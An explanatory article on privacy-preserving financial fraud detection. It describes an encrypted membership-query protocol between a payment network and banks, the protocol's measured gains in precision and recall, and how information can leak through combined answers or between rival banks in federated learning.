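The American and British governments ran a prize challenge for privacy technology that dealt with vertically split data. A payment network held the transactions, and the banks held their customers' details and a flag on each problem account, for example one that was closed or frozen. Vos, Pentyala and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Membership Queries for Federated Anomaly Detection*, describe an entry that reached the final. The network trains a fraud model on its own transactions, with differential privacy, and then checks each new payment against the banks' records:

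1. Each bank lists its customers' account numbers, names and addresses, leaving out every flagged account.
2. The bank turns the list into an encrypted filter and sends it to the network once. Looking up a listed customer gives an encrypted zero. Looking up anything else gives an encrypted random number. The network can't tell the two apart or read the list from the filter.
3. When a payment arrives, the network looks up the sender in the sending bank's filter and the receiver in the receiving bank's. It adds the two encrypted results, which this type of encryption allows, and multiplies the sum by a secret random number.
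4. Both banks multiply the result by secret random numbers of their own and send it back. The network adds their answers.
5. The banks and the network each remove their own part of the encryption. Only the network sees the outcome, which is either zero or a meaningless number.

Suppose the sender is fine, which gives 0, and the receiving bank has flagged the other account, which gives 7. The network multiplies their sum, 7, by 3 and gets 21. The banks multiply that by 2 and 5, getting 42 and 105, which add up to 147. Because the total isn't 0, the network learns that something is wrong. It doesn't know the numbers the banks multiplied by, so it can't get back to the 7 or tell which account it came from. If both lookups had given 0, every later product would be 0 too. The real protocol uses such large numbers that an accidental zero practically never happens.

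A wrong name or address has the same effect as a flag, because the details then match no entry on the list. Any payment with a mismatch gets the highest fraud score, whatever the network's own model predicted.

### What the query adds

Vos and colleagues write that the queries significantly increase precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of frauds caught). They measured the two together, as the area under the precision-recall curve, the score that FP-Fed's designers also used:

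| The network's model | Without the query | With the query |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no noise | 0.943 | 0.964 |
| Logistic regression, ε = 1 | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| Random forest, no noise | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| Random forest, ε = 1 | 0.645 | 0.727 |

For logistic regression, noise at ε = 1 lowered the score by 0.035, and the query recovered about half of that loss. The query helped most where the model was weak. The query alone scored only 0.294.

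The model scored well without the query partly because it used artificial data, which came from Swift. One of its two inputs was whether the sender's instructions and the settlement used the same currency, and in the training data every payment with two different currencies was fraudulent. Real cross-border payments must often involve two currencies legitimately, so in a real network the model would probably be weaker without the query and might gain more from the banks' answers.

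*Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation* (Arora, Beams and colleagues, 2023) describes a winning entry from Visa's research group that uses the flags during training as well. For each payment, the network computes one update as if the receiving account were normal and another as if it were flagged. A cryptographic protocol between the network, the receiving bank and a third party selects the correct update without revealing the flag, and the third party adds noise to the total. The method raised the score from 0.6 to 0.7. The two entries used different models and inputs, so the larger gain doesn't show that this method is better.

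### What one answer gives away

The network can still work out a flag by combining several yes-or-no answers. If a payment from Alice to Bob fails the check and one from Alice to Carol passes, Alice's details must be in order, so the problem lies with Bob. The network sees many payments, and Vos and colleagues acknowledge that it could use overlapping ones in this way. Visa's method has a similar leak, because the decision made by the network's model reveals the flag whenever the flag would change that decision.

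A dishonest network could go further and invent payments. It could pair Bob with an account it knows to be fine, so that the answer would be about Bob alone. The banks wouldn't notice, because the protocol hides from them which account the network is asking about. Vos and colleagues assume that everybody follows the protocol, and suggest legal obligations or financial incentives as reasons to do so. The banks could at least compare the number of queries with the number of payments they handled.

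Adding noise to the answers would cause many false alarms. If banks gave a wrong answer for 1% of payments, there would be about 10,000 more false alarms in a test set with only 1,279 fraudulent payments.

For each query, a bank sends only 160 bytes and the network sends 320. Building a filter for 250,000 accounts takes about 90 seconds. But when a bank freezes an account, the network's checks don't reflect the freeze until the bank rebuilds its filter, so the filter needs frequent updates to be useful against fast-moving fraud.

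### Few participants, and rivals among them

In Project AIKYA, both banks received the average of their two models. If Bank 1 sent 0.2 for a parameter and got back 0.5, Bank 2 must have sent 0.8. Bank 1 could recover Bank 2's whole model this way, and secure aggregation or a TEE on the server would not prevent it, because both banks are meant to receive the average. With five banks of equal size, each can still calculate the sum of the other four models, and four banks that cooperate can calculate the fifth's model.

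Banks have advantages over phone owners. In the NVIDIA study, the organisers issued each site a cryptographically signed kit with its certificates and settings, which makes it hard to fill a round with fake participants. A bank also has engineers who can inspect the software and check the models it receives for alterations meant to expose its records. Contracts can forbid such attacks, and auditors can look for them. Upadhyay and colleagues leave several contractual questions open, including who would own the joint model and how the banks would coordinate new versions.

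Audits are much less useful against a rival that only studies the models it is entitled to receive, because it can do this on its own computers without leaving a trace in anyone else's logs. Monitoring can also help a rival. Roth and colleagues used a central dashboard that displayed each site's performance. In a real group of banks, such a dashboard could show competitors which frauds a bank tends to miss.

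The banks can't hide everything from each other without defeating the purpose of joint training. If Bank 1's detector starts to recognise fraud through dormant accounts, which Bank 1 has never seen, at least one of the other banks must have suffered it. If only one bank has, noise that hid that bank's contribution would also keep the detector from learning about the fraud, just as noise that hid one browser's data would hide a tracker that only that browser had encountered.

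Hiding all of one customer's payments together is a more realistic aim, because the model could still learn from thousands of other customers. Roth and colleagues tested only the guarantee for single payments, so the accuracy a bank would lose by protecting all of a customer's payments is still unknown.
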